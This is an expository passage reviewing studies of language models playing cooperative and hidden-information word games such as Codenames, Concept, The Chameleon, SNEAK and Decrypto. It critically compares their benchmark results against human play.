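A Taboo describer can keep adding detail until the guesser guesses the word, but a Codenames spymaster often has to cover several targets with a one-word clue. Whether the clue works depends on which words the teammate associates most strongly with it, and those associations vary from person to person.

### One clue, two teammates

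Suppose four words are left on the table. *Piano* and *map* belong to the spymaster's team, *river* is neutral and *fish* is the assassin. The clue "scale 2" covers both targets, because pianists practise scales and most maps have a scale, but fish have scales too. The spymaster could give the safer clues "keyboard 1" now and "atlas 1" later, but that would take an extra turn.

We can estimate the risk by scoring each word for how strongly the teammate connects it with "scale", and assuming the teammate makes two picks, each with probability proportional to the scores. A keen pianist's scores might be 6 for *piano*, 3 for *map*, 1 for *fish* and 0 for *river*. The chance of picking *piano* and then *map* is 6/10 × 3/4, and the chance of picking them in the other order is 3/10 × 6/7. The pianist therefore picks both targets about 71% of the time, and the team loses the rest of the time. An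 angler with scores of 6 for *fish*, 3 for *piano* and 1 for *map* would pick both targets only 8% of the time.

A spymaster with some theory of mind would ask what this particular teammate is likely to think of, but could also ask "what would I pick?" The second question works equally well if the teammate happens to think the same way. Two pianists, for example, would do fine with the hint "scale 2" without thinking about each other.

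When two copies of one model win, they may be modelling each other, or they may simply share associations. Changing the teammate helps to separate these explanations. If a spymaster does well with its own copy but badly with a different model or a person, its success with the copy probably depended heavily on shared associations. Success with a new teammate is harder to interpret, since that teammate may have the same associations. The clearest sign of theory of mind would be a spymaster that learns something about each teammate and gives each one different clues on the same board.

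### Like and unlike teammates

Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*. Four of them (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) played in every combination of spymaster and guesser. The other five, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, were paired only with themselves because of costs or usage limits. In the simpler version of the game, a single team tried to find its nine words in as few turns as possible, and hitting the assassin counted as 25 turns. Each pairing played 100 boards.

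For comparison, Stephenson and colleagues ran three older programs that use *word vectors*. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers computed from the words that appear near a given word in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. The spymaster program looks for a clue whose vector is close to those of its targets and far from those of the other words, and the guesser program picks the words whose vectors are closest to the clue's. Word2Vec and GloVe use different sets of vectors, and Combined joins the two sets.

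The table averages the results for each kind of pairing, with each player taking both roles.

| Pairing | Average score in turns (lower is better) | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with its own copy | 10.5 | 15% |
| Two different language models | 10.9 | 17% |
| Word-vector program with its own copy | 5.9 | 0% |
| GloVe with Combined | 5.6 | 0.5% |
| Word2Vec with Combined | 10.9 | 18.5% |
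| Word2Vec with GloVe | 12.3 | 23% |

The word-vector programs never picked a wrong word in 300 games with their own copies, even though they contain nothing that represents a teammate. Shared associations alone are therefore enough for perfect teamwork at Codenames. Many of the clues would baffle a person, such as Stephenson and colleagues' example of "Perry 2" for *Mexico* and *berry*, which an identical program interprets correctly. But this teamwork depends on having a partner with similar associations. Word2Vec's clues were almost unintelligible to GloVe, and vice versa, and Lupu and colleagues report that word-vector players also fail with unfamiliar partners in Decrypto.

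Changing partners hardly hurt the language models' performance. The difference between 15% and 17% could easily be chance, so these models don't seem to have relied on a private code that only their own copies could read. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that language models adapt to a wider range of teammates than the older programs do. The smaller drop in performance supports this, but the level of performance supports it less, since pairs of different language models did about as well as Word2Vec with Combined.

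The new partners also weren't very different from the old ones. The four models learned from large and probably overlapping collections of text, so a clue that draws on widely known facts should work for all of them. In one game o1-preview gave its own copy "Hogwarts 3" for *school*, *spell* and *lion*, and any model trained on text about Harry Potter would have a good chance of guessing those words. Mixed pairs can therefore rule out the quirks of a single model as the explanation, but they can't rule out associations that language models have in common. A word-vector teammate would have been a harder test, but Stephenson and colleagues didn't get reliable results from such teams because the older programs were repeatedly given clues outside their vocabulary ("Hogwarts" is one of the missing words). The researchers also didn't test the models with people.

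How much risk the spymaster took mattered more than whether the two players matched. Sonnet's clues covered 2.0 words on average, and its teams lost 23% of their games, while Llama's covered 1.3, and its teams lost 11%. A cautious guesser could reduce the losses. With Sonnet giving the clues, the team lost 30 games out of 100 when GPT-4o guessed and 18 when Gemini did. Gemini guessed fewer words than the clue's number on 18% of those turns, and GPT-4o did so on 4%. A guesser that is a bit cautious with every partner would produce the same numbers, so they don't show that Gemini adapted to Sonnet.

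Stephenson and colleagues also ran the full game with two teams, each with two copies of one model. The penalty for hitting the assassin is now one lost game instead of 25 turns, so bold play is more worthwhile. They name Sonnet the best model in this version, but GPT-4o won slightly more of its games, 56.5% to Sonnet's 54.7%, if we count games played as either colour and leave out those in which a model faced itself. Llama won 47% and Gemini 42%.

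### Harder boards and faster opponents

In *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025) varied the board and the opponent rather than the partner. They built their version in clembench and had each of 14 models play both spymaster and guesser. The opposing team was a simple program that uncovered a fixed number of its own words every turn, normally one. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, had the best overall result, winning 49% of its 130 games.

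There were 13 conditions with ten boards each. The table shows the average share of completed games that seven of the stronger models won.

| What changed | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Assassins on the board | none: 66% | five: 20% |
| Categories such as fish or fruit | each within one group: 100% | spread over all groups: 16% |
| Opponent's words per turn | none: 73% | one: 37%; two: 3% |
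| Concreteness | concrete words: 60% | abstract words: 32% |
| Ambiguity | one meaning: 56% | several meanings: 34% |
| Frequency | rare words: 50% | common words: 34% |

All seven models won every completed game on the boards where each category belonged to one side. The spymaster only had to name the category, as when o3-mini gave "animal" for *mule*, *cheetah*, *carp* and *guppy*. When Hakimov and colleagues spread the categories over both teams, the neutral words and the assassin, a category name fit the wrong words as well as the right ones, so the spymaster had to connect words across categories.

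Playing against a faster opponent mostly tested how many words a team could find per turn. An opponent with eight words that uncovers two at a time finishes in four turns, so a team with nine words has to find more than two per turn to beat it. DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the seven models to average more than two (2.2), and the only one to win any of these games. Against an opponent that did nothing, a team could lose only through its own mistakes, and the models still lost about a quarter of the time.

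The smaller differences are less certain, because every model played the same ten boards in a given condition, and a few difficult boards would lower every model's average. Most models did better with rare words than with common ones, perhaps because common words tend to have more meanings and so more accidental links to a clue. Hakimov and colleagues had expected common words to be easier, as they are for people.

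### When two copies misunderstand each other

In Hakimov and colleagues' version, the spymaster also has to list the words it has in mind. The Game Master hides that list from the guesser, so the researchers can compare the words the spymaster intended with the ones the guesser chose. On one board of abstract words, o3-mini gave the clue "beyond" for *afterworld*, *existentialism* and *imposition*. The guesser, also o3-mini, picked *extent*, *endlessness* and *afterworld*. The first two belonged to the opponent, and the team went on to lose.

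The players shared these associations, so a mismatch can't explain this failure. Checking the board from the guesser's side would probably have shown that *endlessness* fits "beyond" better than *imposition* does. The spymaster seems to have chosen a word that could be linked to each target without checking which words the clue would suggest to the guesser. Stephenson and colleagues saw similar lapses. Llama gave "spark 2" when the assassin was *bolt*, and GPT-4o gave "picnic 2" with *plate* and *beach* among its targets when *jam* was a wrong answer on the board. The guesser picked *plate* and then *jam*.

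Guessers can also ignore what a clue reveals about the spymaster's intentions. In one of Stephenson and colleagues' games, the clue was "wizard 1". The guesser correctly picked *staff*, then used the optional extra guess on *hood*, which belonged to the other team. The number 1 was a strong sign that the spymaster had only one word in mind, even though *hood* also goes with "wizard". The rules allow the extra guess mainly so that players can return to a word they missed on an earlier turn. The models o1-preview and o1-mini used it on about 15% of their turns, usually because they had found another word that fitted the current clue.

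These mistakes are more informative than the wins, because a win between two copies fits either explanation, while a clue that leads the spymaster's own copy to the wrong words suggests that the spymaster didn't work out what its partner would do. But the mistakes are selected examples from models of 2024 and early 2025, and neither study measured how often they happened.

### Newer models and other partners

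Later results are hard to compare with these. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a 2025 contest in which 76 teams of researchers entered agents for Codenames and three other games. In the final stage, 339 of the 879 Codenames games (39%) ended because a spymaster gave an illegal clue that directly revealed a hidden word, so the Codenames ranking partly measures how well agents avoided this error. In a ranking that combined Codenames with two games that don't involve word associations, a model with only 8 billion weights, which its developers had trained on the games, finished ahead of agents that ran GPT-5 with a prompt. Because the ranking is combined, it doesn't show which of them gives better clues.

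Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, built a different partner into the training itself. They trained three small Qwen3 models on a simplified Codenames with no neutral words and no assassin. To score a clue, they passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which guessed. The reward was

share of targets found − share of other words picked − share of guesses not on the board

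A clue that only another Qwen would understand gets little reward under this rule. The models could still learn what Gemini in particular tends to pick, and so rely on associations they share with it. Pairing the trained spymaster with a third model, or a person, would show how much of the skill carries over to other partners. Deshpande and colleagues were mainly interested in creativity, and report that the largest model improved on eight of ten creativity tests.

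Outside word games, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) offers early evidence from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Playing with copies of itself, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, while o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok and one or more o4-minis scored in between. Conventional game-playing programs, trained from scratch with copies of themselves, do much worse with unfamiliar partners. As in Codenames, language models seem to interpret one another's hints reasonably well from the start, as one would expect if they had learned similar habits from similar text.

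None of these players had to adjust to a particular teammate over time. Stephenson and colleagues describe a 2024 program, the Adaptive Codenames Ensemble, that does so by switching between several clue-givers according to the teammate's guesses. *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024) describes playing well despite uncertainty about the partner as a major remaining challenge for Codenames programs.

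### When the partner is a person

People are a better test than another model, because their associations don't come from the same training. Researchers have tested older Codenames programs with people. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) describes a clue-scoring method, DETECT, that helped human guessers identify the intended words. Comparable results for people playing with recent language models are hard to find, and the closest experiment uses pictures.

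In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of players take turns describing ten abstract figures, which their partner tried to pick from a grid. The players learned after every turn whether the choice was right, and went through all the figures five times. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5. The experiment took place in October 2025, with GPT-5 set to a low level of reasoning.

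Pairs of people improved from 81% correct in the first round to 93% in the last. GPT-5 pairs started at 56% but reached 99% by the fourth round. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70% by the end. Since GPT-5 did well with a copy of itself and people did well with each other, neither side's ability alone explains the mixed pairs' poor result.

The GPT-5 pairs started low, which they shouldn't have if copies succeed only because they already think alike. Jones and colleagues conclude that the copies built up conventions from the conversation itself. The two copies reused each other's wording far more than people did, and their descriptions stayed at almost 60 words, while people's shrank to about six. But the mixed pairs also had a conversation and feedback to learn from. The copies seem to have shared a way of using that material, which the person and GPT-5 didn't.

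In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to be brief and to use comparisons such as "leaping dancer", as people do, instead of listing triangles. The mixed pairs' messages became as short as those between people. Their accuracy rose somewhat but stayed well below that of human pairs, so the difference in style explains only part of the gap. Some of the rest may come from how GPT-5 processes images, which wouldn't matter in Codenames. Still, GPT-5's near-perfect score with a copy of itself was a poor predictor of its score with a person.

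### Reading people's hints in Concept

The board game Concept reverses the roles, with people giving the hints and models guessing. The hint-giver can't speak or write, only mark icons on a board of 118, each standing for a general idea. A green pawn shows the main category, and other coloured pieces add details. For the Eiffel Tower, a player might mark "building" and "metal" in green, then "location, country, flag" in red, with the colours blue, white and red below it. The red pieces describe the flag of the country where the tower stands, so a guesser who applies them to the tower itself will look for a blue, white and red building.

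Gevers and Daelemans collected logs of real games from the website Board Game Arena and gave the hints to seven models released between September 2024 and August 2025. People found the answer in 92% of 1,103 English rounds. The models, given all the final hints and ten guesses, found it in 27% to 35% of rounds. Without the rounds in which the hint-giver had removed the main hint before the end, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 39%. The models mostly scored lower in French, Dutch and Spanish, although people did just as well in those languages.

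Every model did worse in a second version, which showed the hints developing step by step along with the human players' wrong guesses. Llama 3.3 fell from 35% to 25%. Gevers and Daelemans had expected this version to help, because a change in the hints shows what the hint-giver thinks went wrong. If someone guesses "Big Ben" and the hint-giver adds a French flag, the guesser should infer that the type of building was right and the country wrong. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that the models have trouble reading the hint-giver's intentions and giving up a first interpretation. The models often repeated guesses that the prompt listed as wrong, and sometimes named things that weren't buildings when the main hint was "building".

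A model that repeats an answer already listed as wrong has clearly failed to revise. The lower scores are weaker evidence of this failure, because the step-by-step version also changed the number of guesses. At each step, a model got as many guesses as the human players had used, a total of fewer than ten in most rounds, and it had to use some of them before the later hints appeared.

Comparing 92% with 35% also overstates the gap between people and models. People had unlimited guesses, and they solved only 63% of rounds within the first ten. Six of the seven models were limited to ten tokens per answer, which left no room to reason. The seventh, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it answers, but it had a limit of 1,000 tokens and sometimes ran out before guessing. We can therefore infer little from these scores about what a current model could do with enough tokens to reason.

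Finally, the hints were meant for the human players. A hint-giver in Concept watches the guesses come in and adds hints to correct that guesser's mistakes, so the models got hints that addressed other people's misunderstandings instead of their own. To find out how much of the gap this explains, researchers could show the same logs to people who weren't in the original game and allow them ten guesses.

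## The Chameleon: showing that you know the word without giving it away

In The Chameleon, a party game from 2017, one player is both the bluffer and the eavesdropper of the *violin* example. Big Potato's *How to Play The Chameleon* describes a game for four to six people. The dealer turns over a card with a topic, such as food, and 16 related words. Everyone except the chameleon learns which word is the secret from two dice and a code card. Each player then says one word related to the secret, and the chameleon has to make something up. The players debate who was bluffing, then vote. If they accuse the wrong person, the chameleon wins. If they accuse the chameleon, it gets one guess at the secret and wins if the guess is right.

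The holders therefore have to manage two things, and their chance of winning is

P(win) = P(they catch the chameleon) × P(the chameleon then guesses wrong)

A more revealing hint raises the first number and lowers the second. Against an ideal listener, as in the *violin* example, every hint involves this tradeoff.

Karabag and colleagues worked out how often the holders could win in theory, and then had language models play. In their slightly simplified version of the game, there is no discussion, everyone votes at the same time, and the only outcomes are a win or a loss.

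### How often the holders could win

There are N players and K words on the card. For each word *w*, D(w) is the probability distribution over hints from a player who knows that the secret word is *w*. Karabag and colleagues assume that the players agree on these distributions before the game, so the chameleon knows the distributions but not the secret word.

A *concealing* strategy gives nearly the same hints whatever the secret is. The measure is the KL divergence between D(w) and D(v), which is the average log likelihood ratio in favour of *w* over *v* when a holder of *w* gives the hint. If it is at most α for every pair of words, a good chameleon can hold the others to

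P(win) ≤ 1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K)

The chameleon does this by bluffing, as in the *violin* example. When α is small, nobody can tell a bluffed hint from a real one, and the vote is little better than picking one of the N players at random.

At α = 0 the hints carry no information at all. Suppose everyone says "food" whatever the secret is, and everyone has agreed to vote for the first speaker. The order is random, so with four players the first speaker is the chameleon a quarter of the time. The chameleon has learned nothing, so with 16 words its guess is wrong 15 times out of 16. The holders win with probability

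1/4 × 15/16 = 15/64, or about 23%

In general the figure is (K − 1)/(NK). Voting at random would do just as well as voting for the first speaker.

A *revealing* strategy gives clearly different hints for different words. Here the measure is the L1 distance, which adds up the gaps between the two probabilities of each hint. It is 0 if two words produce the same hints equally often and 2 if they have no hints in common. When the distance is at least α for every pair of words, and α is at least 1, the bound that Karabag and colleagues give is

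P(win) ≤ 6(K − 1) × ((2 − α)/α)^((N − 1)α/(2α − 2))

N is in the exponent, so the holders' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as the group grows. Every extra holder gives the chameleon another hint to compare with the words on the card. At α = 2, one hint is enough to identify the word, and the holders never win.

The exponent in this formula is larger than the proof supports. The proof gives (N − 1)α²/(16(α − 1)), which still produces an exponential decline but hardly limits a game with four players and 16 words, unless the words share almost no hints. To show that a group of models reveals too much, we need to measure how often the chameleon actually guesses the word.

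The holders can beat 23% by revealing the word in stages. In Karabag and colleagues' artificial example, players name sets of words instead of giving ordinary hints. With four players and 15 words, the first player names 12 words that include the secret. The second keeps nine of those, the third six and the last three. The chameleon must also cross off three words on its turn, without knowing which word is the secret. It crosses off the secret with probability 1/5 if it goes first, rising to 1/2 if it goes last. The holders notice the mistake at once, give no further information and vote for the player who made it. The chameleon then knows the secret is one of the three words it crossed off, so it still guesses right a third of the time. If nobody crosses off the secret, the holders vote for the first speaker as before.

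The guarantee for this strategy is

P(win) ≥ ((log(N + 1) + 0.4)/N) × (m − 1)/m, where m = K/(N + 1)

With four players and 15 words, it is about 33%. A one-word hint such as "strings" for *violin* can work similarly.

### A hundred games per model

In the main experiment, three copies of one model played the holders and GPT-5 played the chameleon. Karabag and colleagues ran 100 games for each of six models, using 20 cards from the board game and 54 that GPT-4o wrote.

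| Holders | Caught the chameleon | Chameleon then guessed right | Holders won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

Gemini's group had the best result. It caught the chameleon in 35% of games, and the chameleon then guessed wrong 17% of the time, so the group won 6% of games (0.35 × 0.17). The GPT-5 group caught the chameleon in 64% of games but won none, because the chameleon always guessed the word. To match the players who always say "food", the GPT-5 group would have needed the chameleon to guess wrong in more than a third of the games where it was caught.

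Random voting would catch the chameleon 25% of the time, and five of the six groups did better. Llama's 29% could easily be luck, but the three OpenAI models clearly used information from the hints.

Karabag and colleagues excluded some games, such as those in which GPT-5's reasoning and answer ran past 5,000 tokens. Of the 100 games with GPT-5 on both sides, only 84 were valid. Even if the holders had won all 16 of the excluded games, they would still have won only 16% of the total.

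The order of play probably explains why the other players caught GPT-5 so often even though it could always name the word. A chameleon that speaks first has heard no hints, and one that speaks second has heard only one. By the time it has to guess the word, it has heard hints from all three holders.

The chameleon usually doesn't need all three hints. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 in every role, the chameleon named the word about 85% of the time from the first holder's hint alone, and about 95% of the time from all three. Karabag and colleagues used a cruder method, counting the web pages on which a hint appeared together with each of the 16 words. With a single hint from GPT-4o, this method picked out the secret word about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for a random guess.

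Later hints gave away less. When the chameleon saw a later hint without the first one, its accuracy dropped significantly. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models may have noticed that they were revealing too much and changed their strategy. A simpler explanation is that the first player had already used the most obvious word. The rules allow players to repeat a hint, but a model that avoids repetition has to choose a word less closely related to the secret word.

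How well the holders keep the word secret also depends on which model plays the chameleon. Qwen's holders won 11% of their games against another Qwen, because that chameleon guessed the word correctly only 71% of the time after they caught it. The same holders won 2% against GPT-5, which was harder to catch and better at guessing.

### What the prompts said about hiding the word

The prompt told the models to protect the word, so these losses are some evidence about their discretion. It opened with the aim of unmasking the chameleon "without giving away the secret word" and explained that a chameleon who had lost the vote could still win by guessing the word. It also warned that a hint that was "too obvious" might tip off the chameleon, while one that was "too cryptic" might make the other players suspicious. The prompt repeated both warnings just before each hint. Its wording is almost unchanged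 from Big Potato's rules for people. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses nearly the same prompt to study what goes on inside models during the game.

In the sample game that Karabag and colleagues print, the secret is *industrial revolution*, from a card of 16 historical periods. The first two players say "Factory" and "Steam". A GPT-4.1 player that was given the secret then adds "Textiles", and the last player says "Coal". Each hint is a reasonable related word, but together they leave little doubt about which period is the secret.

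The prompt left the holders to judge how good the chameleon would be at guessing. "Steam" might be a sensible risk against a tired human player, but it is a bad one against GPT-5. Karabag and colleagues think the models misjudge this, believing their clues strike a balance when other players can infer far more from them than the models intended.

A group reaches 23% only if all the holders say nothing useful, and the models had no chance to agree on a strategy. A single holder who says "food" while the others say "roast" and "wings" will probably attract their votes. The comparison with 23% therefore shows that each group as a whole did badly, but it doesn't show that any one model chose the wrong word given what its partners were doing.

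No people took part, so we don't know how often three human holders would beat GPT-5. Big Potato's instructions include a variant in which the dealer turns the card face down after the hints, to make it harder for the chameleon to work out the word. This suggests that people's hints give away the word too.

### Asking for vaguer hints, and forcing them

Karabag and colleagues then tried to make two of the models more discreet. The simple method was to tell the holders to aim for level 1 on a scale from 1, "very cryptic and concealing", to 10, highly revealing.

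The other way was to alter the model's internal activity, as Candussio and colleagues did with Gemma in Taboo. Karabag and colleagues averaged the activity in a middle layer when the model was instructed to play at level 3, and did the same for level 9. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction for how much a hint reveals. They then left out the instruction and pushed the activity along this direction, towards concealment, while the model chose its hint.

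The table shows games in which the chameleon was a copy of the same model, without any changes.

| Holders | Caught the chameleon | Chameleon then guessed right | Holders won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard prompt | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Llama, told to be cryptic | 22% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama, activity altered | 21% | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen, standard prompt | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Qwen, told to be cryptic | 40% | 68% | 13% |
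| Qwen, activity altered | 41% | 56% | 18% |

The instruction made Llama's hints vaguer, but the holders recognised each other less well, and they won about as often as before. Altering the activity had a stronger effect. For *machu picchu*, on a card of world wonders, the holders' hints went from "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru" to "Mountain", "Fog" and "Terrain". For *pizza*, they went from "Cheese", "Italy" and "Oven" to "herb", "mushroom" and "yeast".

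But Llama's holders also got worse at catching the chameleon, and their votes were now no better than chance. Qwen's holders seem to have hidden the word better without getting worse at catching the chameleon. The chameleons' correct guesses fell from 71% to 56%, but with only about 40 chameleons in each condition, that drop could be chance. Against GPT-5 as the chameleon, the altered Llama won 7% of its games and the altered Qwen won 3%.

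Karabag and colleagues conclude that the models have a latent ability to conceal the secret, which instructions don't bring out. The Machu Picchu hints partly support this, since the altered model still found words that fit both the secret and several other wonders. But a good player would also have to judge how vague to be in each situation. Here the researchers chose the level of vagueness, and no setting brought a group up to 23%.

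They also looked at where Llama's activity fell along this direction when it had no instruction about how much to reveal. It was near level 6, in the middle of the scale, which they take as a sign that the model thinks it is being moderate. They may be right, but the middle position may instead reflect the prompt's request for a hint that is neither too obvious nor too cryptic.

Training can also change how much models reveal. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three other games with hidden roles and then tested it on The Chameleon. Before training, it played very badly. When the secret word was *handball*, the holders gave the hint "handball" three times, and the chameleon guessed it. In *SocialGym* (2026), He, Zhou and Sap found other models disclosing the secret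 outright too.

The first stage of training had Qwen imitate the turns of winning players. Afterward, the holders in The Chameleon named the secret word in 28% of their speeches, down from 90%. On the *handball* card they now said "net" and "court", and the chameleon guessed "basketball" and lost.

In the second stage, He and colleagues rewarded the model for winning the three training games. Holders then gave the secret word itself as their hint 20% of the time, up from 5% after the first stage, and the rate also rose in all ten repeat runs. In Werewolves, one of the training games, villagers do better when they share what they know, so the reward may have taught the model to be more open, which is a bad habit in The Chameleon.

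### Scoring a single hint

A full game tests several skills at once, because a group can lose through bad hints, bad votes or a clever chameleon. SNEAK, the benchmark by Avsian and Heck, tests only how well a model gives hints. Each of its 1,394 items has a category, a list of ten to twelve words and a secret from the list. A model writes one hint of up to five words. Other language models then play the ally, which knows the secret and tries to find the real hint among five decoys, and the eavesdropper, which tries to pick the secret from the list.

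Let *a* be the probability that the ally gives to the real hint, and *e* the probability that the eavesdropper gives to the secret. With M hints to choose from (six here) and W words on the list, the scores are

Utility = (a − 1/M) ÷ (1 − 1/M)

Leakage = (e − 1/W) ÷ (1 − 1/W)

SoftScore = Utility × (1 − Leakage)

The first two formulas rescale the probabilities so that guessing at random gives 0 and certainty gives 1. Avsian and Heck count negative values as 0 and report everything out of 100. When both weights are 1, the product that Lupu and colleagues' speaker tries to maximise in Decrypto has the same form as the SoftScore.

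Suppose the hint for *hat* is "rabbit". The ally gives *hat* a probability of 0.9, and an eavesdropper with twelve words to choose from gives it 0.2. Utility is then 0.88 and leakage 0.13, for a SoftScore of about 77. In Avsian and Heck's results, the hint "Mind" for *psychology*, on a list of school subjects, had a SoftScore of only 2.5 because leakage was 97.5 out of 100, even though the ally always recognised the hint.

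The table gives averages for people, a selection of models and two simple baselines. One baseline rephrases the category, and the other gives a synonym of the secret.

| Source of the hint | Utility | Leakage | SoftScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| Category restated | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.5 | 75.4 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
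| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Synonym of the secret | 75.7 | 71.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would have scored higher by ignoring the secret and restating the category. At first sight, this is the same result as in the full game.

But the baseline's utility score of 31.5 is suspiciously high. A hint that fits every word on the list doesn't show that the player knows the secret word, so its utility should be close to 0. The score was probably higher because the decoys sounded odd. For *cocktail*, they included "potable" and "drinkable", which an ally biased toward natural wording would avoid regardless of the secret word.

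Avsian and Heck repeated the scoring with decoys that a language model had written. The SoftScore of the restated-category baseline fell from 28.4 to 14.5, while GPT-5.4's stayed at about 21 and Gemma's dropped only to 31.6. All the models they retested then scored higher than the baseline.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is also doubtful. Its hints had only about twice the utility of a random dictionary word, and their leakage was low as well, so they gave the other players little information. Avsian and Heck don't explain this. A model in 2026 should be able to think of a word related to *dog*, so a fault in how the software ran the model or read its replies seems more likely.

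The eavesdropper's score also depends on which model plays the eavesdropper. Opus's hints had a leakage of 57 with Mixtral-8x7B in that role and 77 with Llama-3.3-70B. Avsian and Heck average the results of three eavesdropper models and compare them with the guesses of people, who identified the secret from a hint 45% of the time. The models' choice matched the most popular human choice on two thirds of the items, but the correlation between the probability the models gave to the secret and the share of people who guessed it was only 0.39. The scores are therefore a rough guide to which hints would give a word away to a human listener, but are unreliable for any single hint.

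### People had different instructions

The main result of SNEAK is that people scored 59.2 and the best model scored 34.9. Avsian and Heck conclude that people outperform all the models by a large margin, but the people and the models had different tasks.

The prompt instructed the models to write a message that would "strongly hint at the secret word" and help distinguish it from the other words on the list. They were to avoid messages that would apply equally well to many of the words, and to think about what property "uniquely characterizes the secret". They also had to avoid the word itself and direct synonyms, but the prompt never mentioned a listener who would try to guess the word. The only clue to this was the name of the game.

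The people read that their message should make it hard for someone without the secret to guess it confidently, and that they should avoid the most distinctive feature if it would make the secret easy to guess. The instructions also contrasted hints that were too obvious or too private with better ones.

"Fetch" for *dog*, with a utility of 100 and a leakage of 99.9, is therefore an excellent answer to the prompt the models got, but it would be a terrible answer to the one people got. DeepSeek's average scores look like those of a model that did exactly what the prompt asked. High leakage under these instructions is evidence that the models followed them, but it doesn't show how they would have hinted if asked to be discreet.

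The people also had more attempts at each item. Three people wrote hints for 117 items, one item from each category, and Avsian and Heck kept the highest-scoring of the three hints for each item. Each model wrote one hint for each of the 1,394 items. Avsian and Heck describe the human figure as an approximate upper bound, but they compare it with the models' averages.

A stricter score that they also report gives an idea of how much this could matter. It counts a hint as a success only if the ally's first choice is the real hint and the eavesdropper's first choice is not the secret. People succeeded on 54.7% of items with the best of their three hints. If every hint had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

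1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.547, so p ≈ 0.23

In that case a typical hint from one person would succeed about 23% of the time, against 21% for Opus and GPT-5.4 and 34% for Gemma. The true figure for people is probably higher, because some words are harder than others, and three attempts help less when all three people struggle with the same words. It could be anywhere from the low twenties to the low fifties. The average over all the human hints would give the true figure, but Avsian and Heck report only the best ones.

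A fair comparison would give models and people the same 117 items and the instructions that people received, and would score one hint from each. Until someone runs that comparison, we can't conclude from SNEAK whether people are better than models at this kind of hinting.

For more than half of the 117 words, at least one person in three found a hint that the ally recognised and that didn't lead the eavesdropper to the secret. So neither the words nor the scoring made it inevitable that the models' hints would leak so much.

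The models can also give less revealing hints when the procedure changes. Avsian and Heck had the model write a hint for the secret and then a second hint based on the first. With Gemma, leakage fell from 59 to 26 and utility from 92 to 63, which raised the SoftScore from 34.9 to 40.8. Qwen3-235B's SoftScore rose from 25.6 to 33.6. GPT-5.4 gained less than two points, and its leakage rose.

The kind of association also seems to matter. Hints that named a time or an action, such as "Thanksgiving" for *turkey*, did well while leaking relatively little, perhaps for the same reason as "rabbit".

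Karabag and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that models reveal too much. Their prompt warned the holders about obvious hints, yet the chameleon named the word at least 82% of the time after the holders had voted it out. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran at a low level of reasoning, which may have limited its ability to check how its hint would look to a player without the word.

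## Decrypto: hints a partner can read and an eavesdropper cannot

In The Chameleon, the secret is the only thing the allies know that the eavesdropper doesn't. In Decrypto, the holder and the ally share four words that the eavesdropper can't see, and they use these words to pass a new secret every turn. A hint can therefore be clear to the ally but almost useless to the eavesdropper.

### How a turn works

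In Lupu and colleagues' three-player version, the holder and the ally see the same four numbered keywords throughout the game, and the eavesdropper never sees them. Each turn, the holder alone gets a code of three different digits, such as 3-1-4. The holder then gives three public hints, one for each digit, in order. The hints must refer to the meaning of the keywords, not their spelling or sound.

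The ally and the eavesdropper guess the code separately, and then everyone sees both guesses and the right answer. A wrong guess by the ally is a *miscommunication*, and a right guess by the eavesdropper is an *interception*. The team loses after two miscommunications or two interceptions, and wins if it gets through eight turns.

The table shows the first two turns of a sample game that Lupu and colleagues print.

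| Keyword | Hint on turn 1 (code 3-1-4) | Hint on turn 2 (code 3-4-1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. condition | pristine | shampoo |
| 2. task | – | – |
| 3. issue | problem | github |
| 4. device | iphone | xbox |

On the first turn, the eavesdropper can only guess at random among the 24 possible codes, because nothing it has seen connects "problem" with the number 3. It guessed 2-1-3. Once the code is public, everyone can see which hint went with which number, and this record grows every turn.

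By the second turn, the eavesdropper can use the record. "Xbox" clearly belongs with "iphone", so it stands for 4. "Shampoo" has something in common with "pristine", so it probably stands for 1. "Github" could be 3 or the unused 2. The eavesdropper guessed 2-4-1 and got only the first digit wrong.

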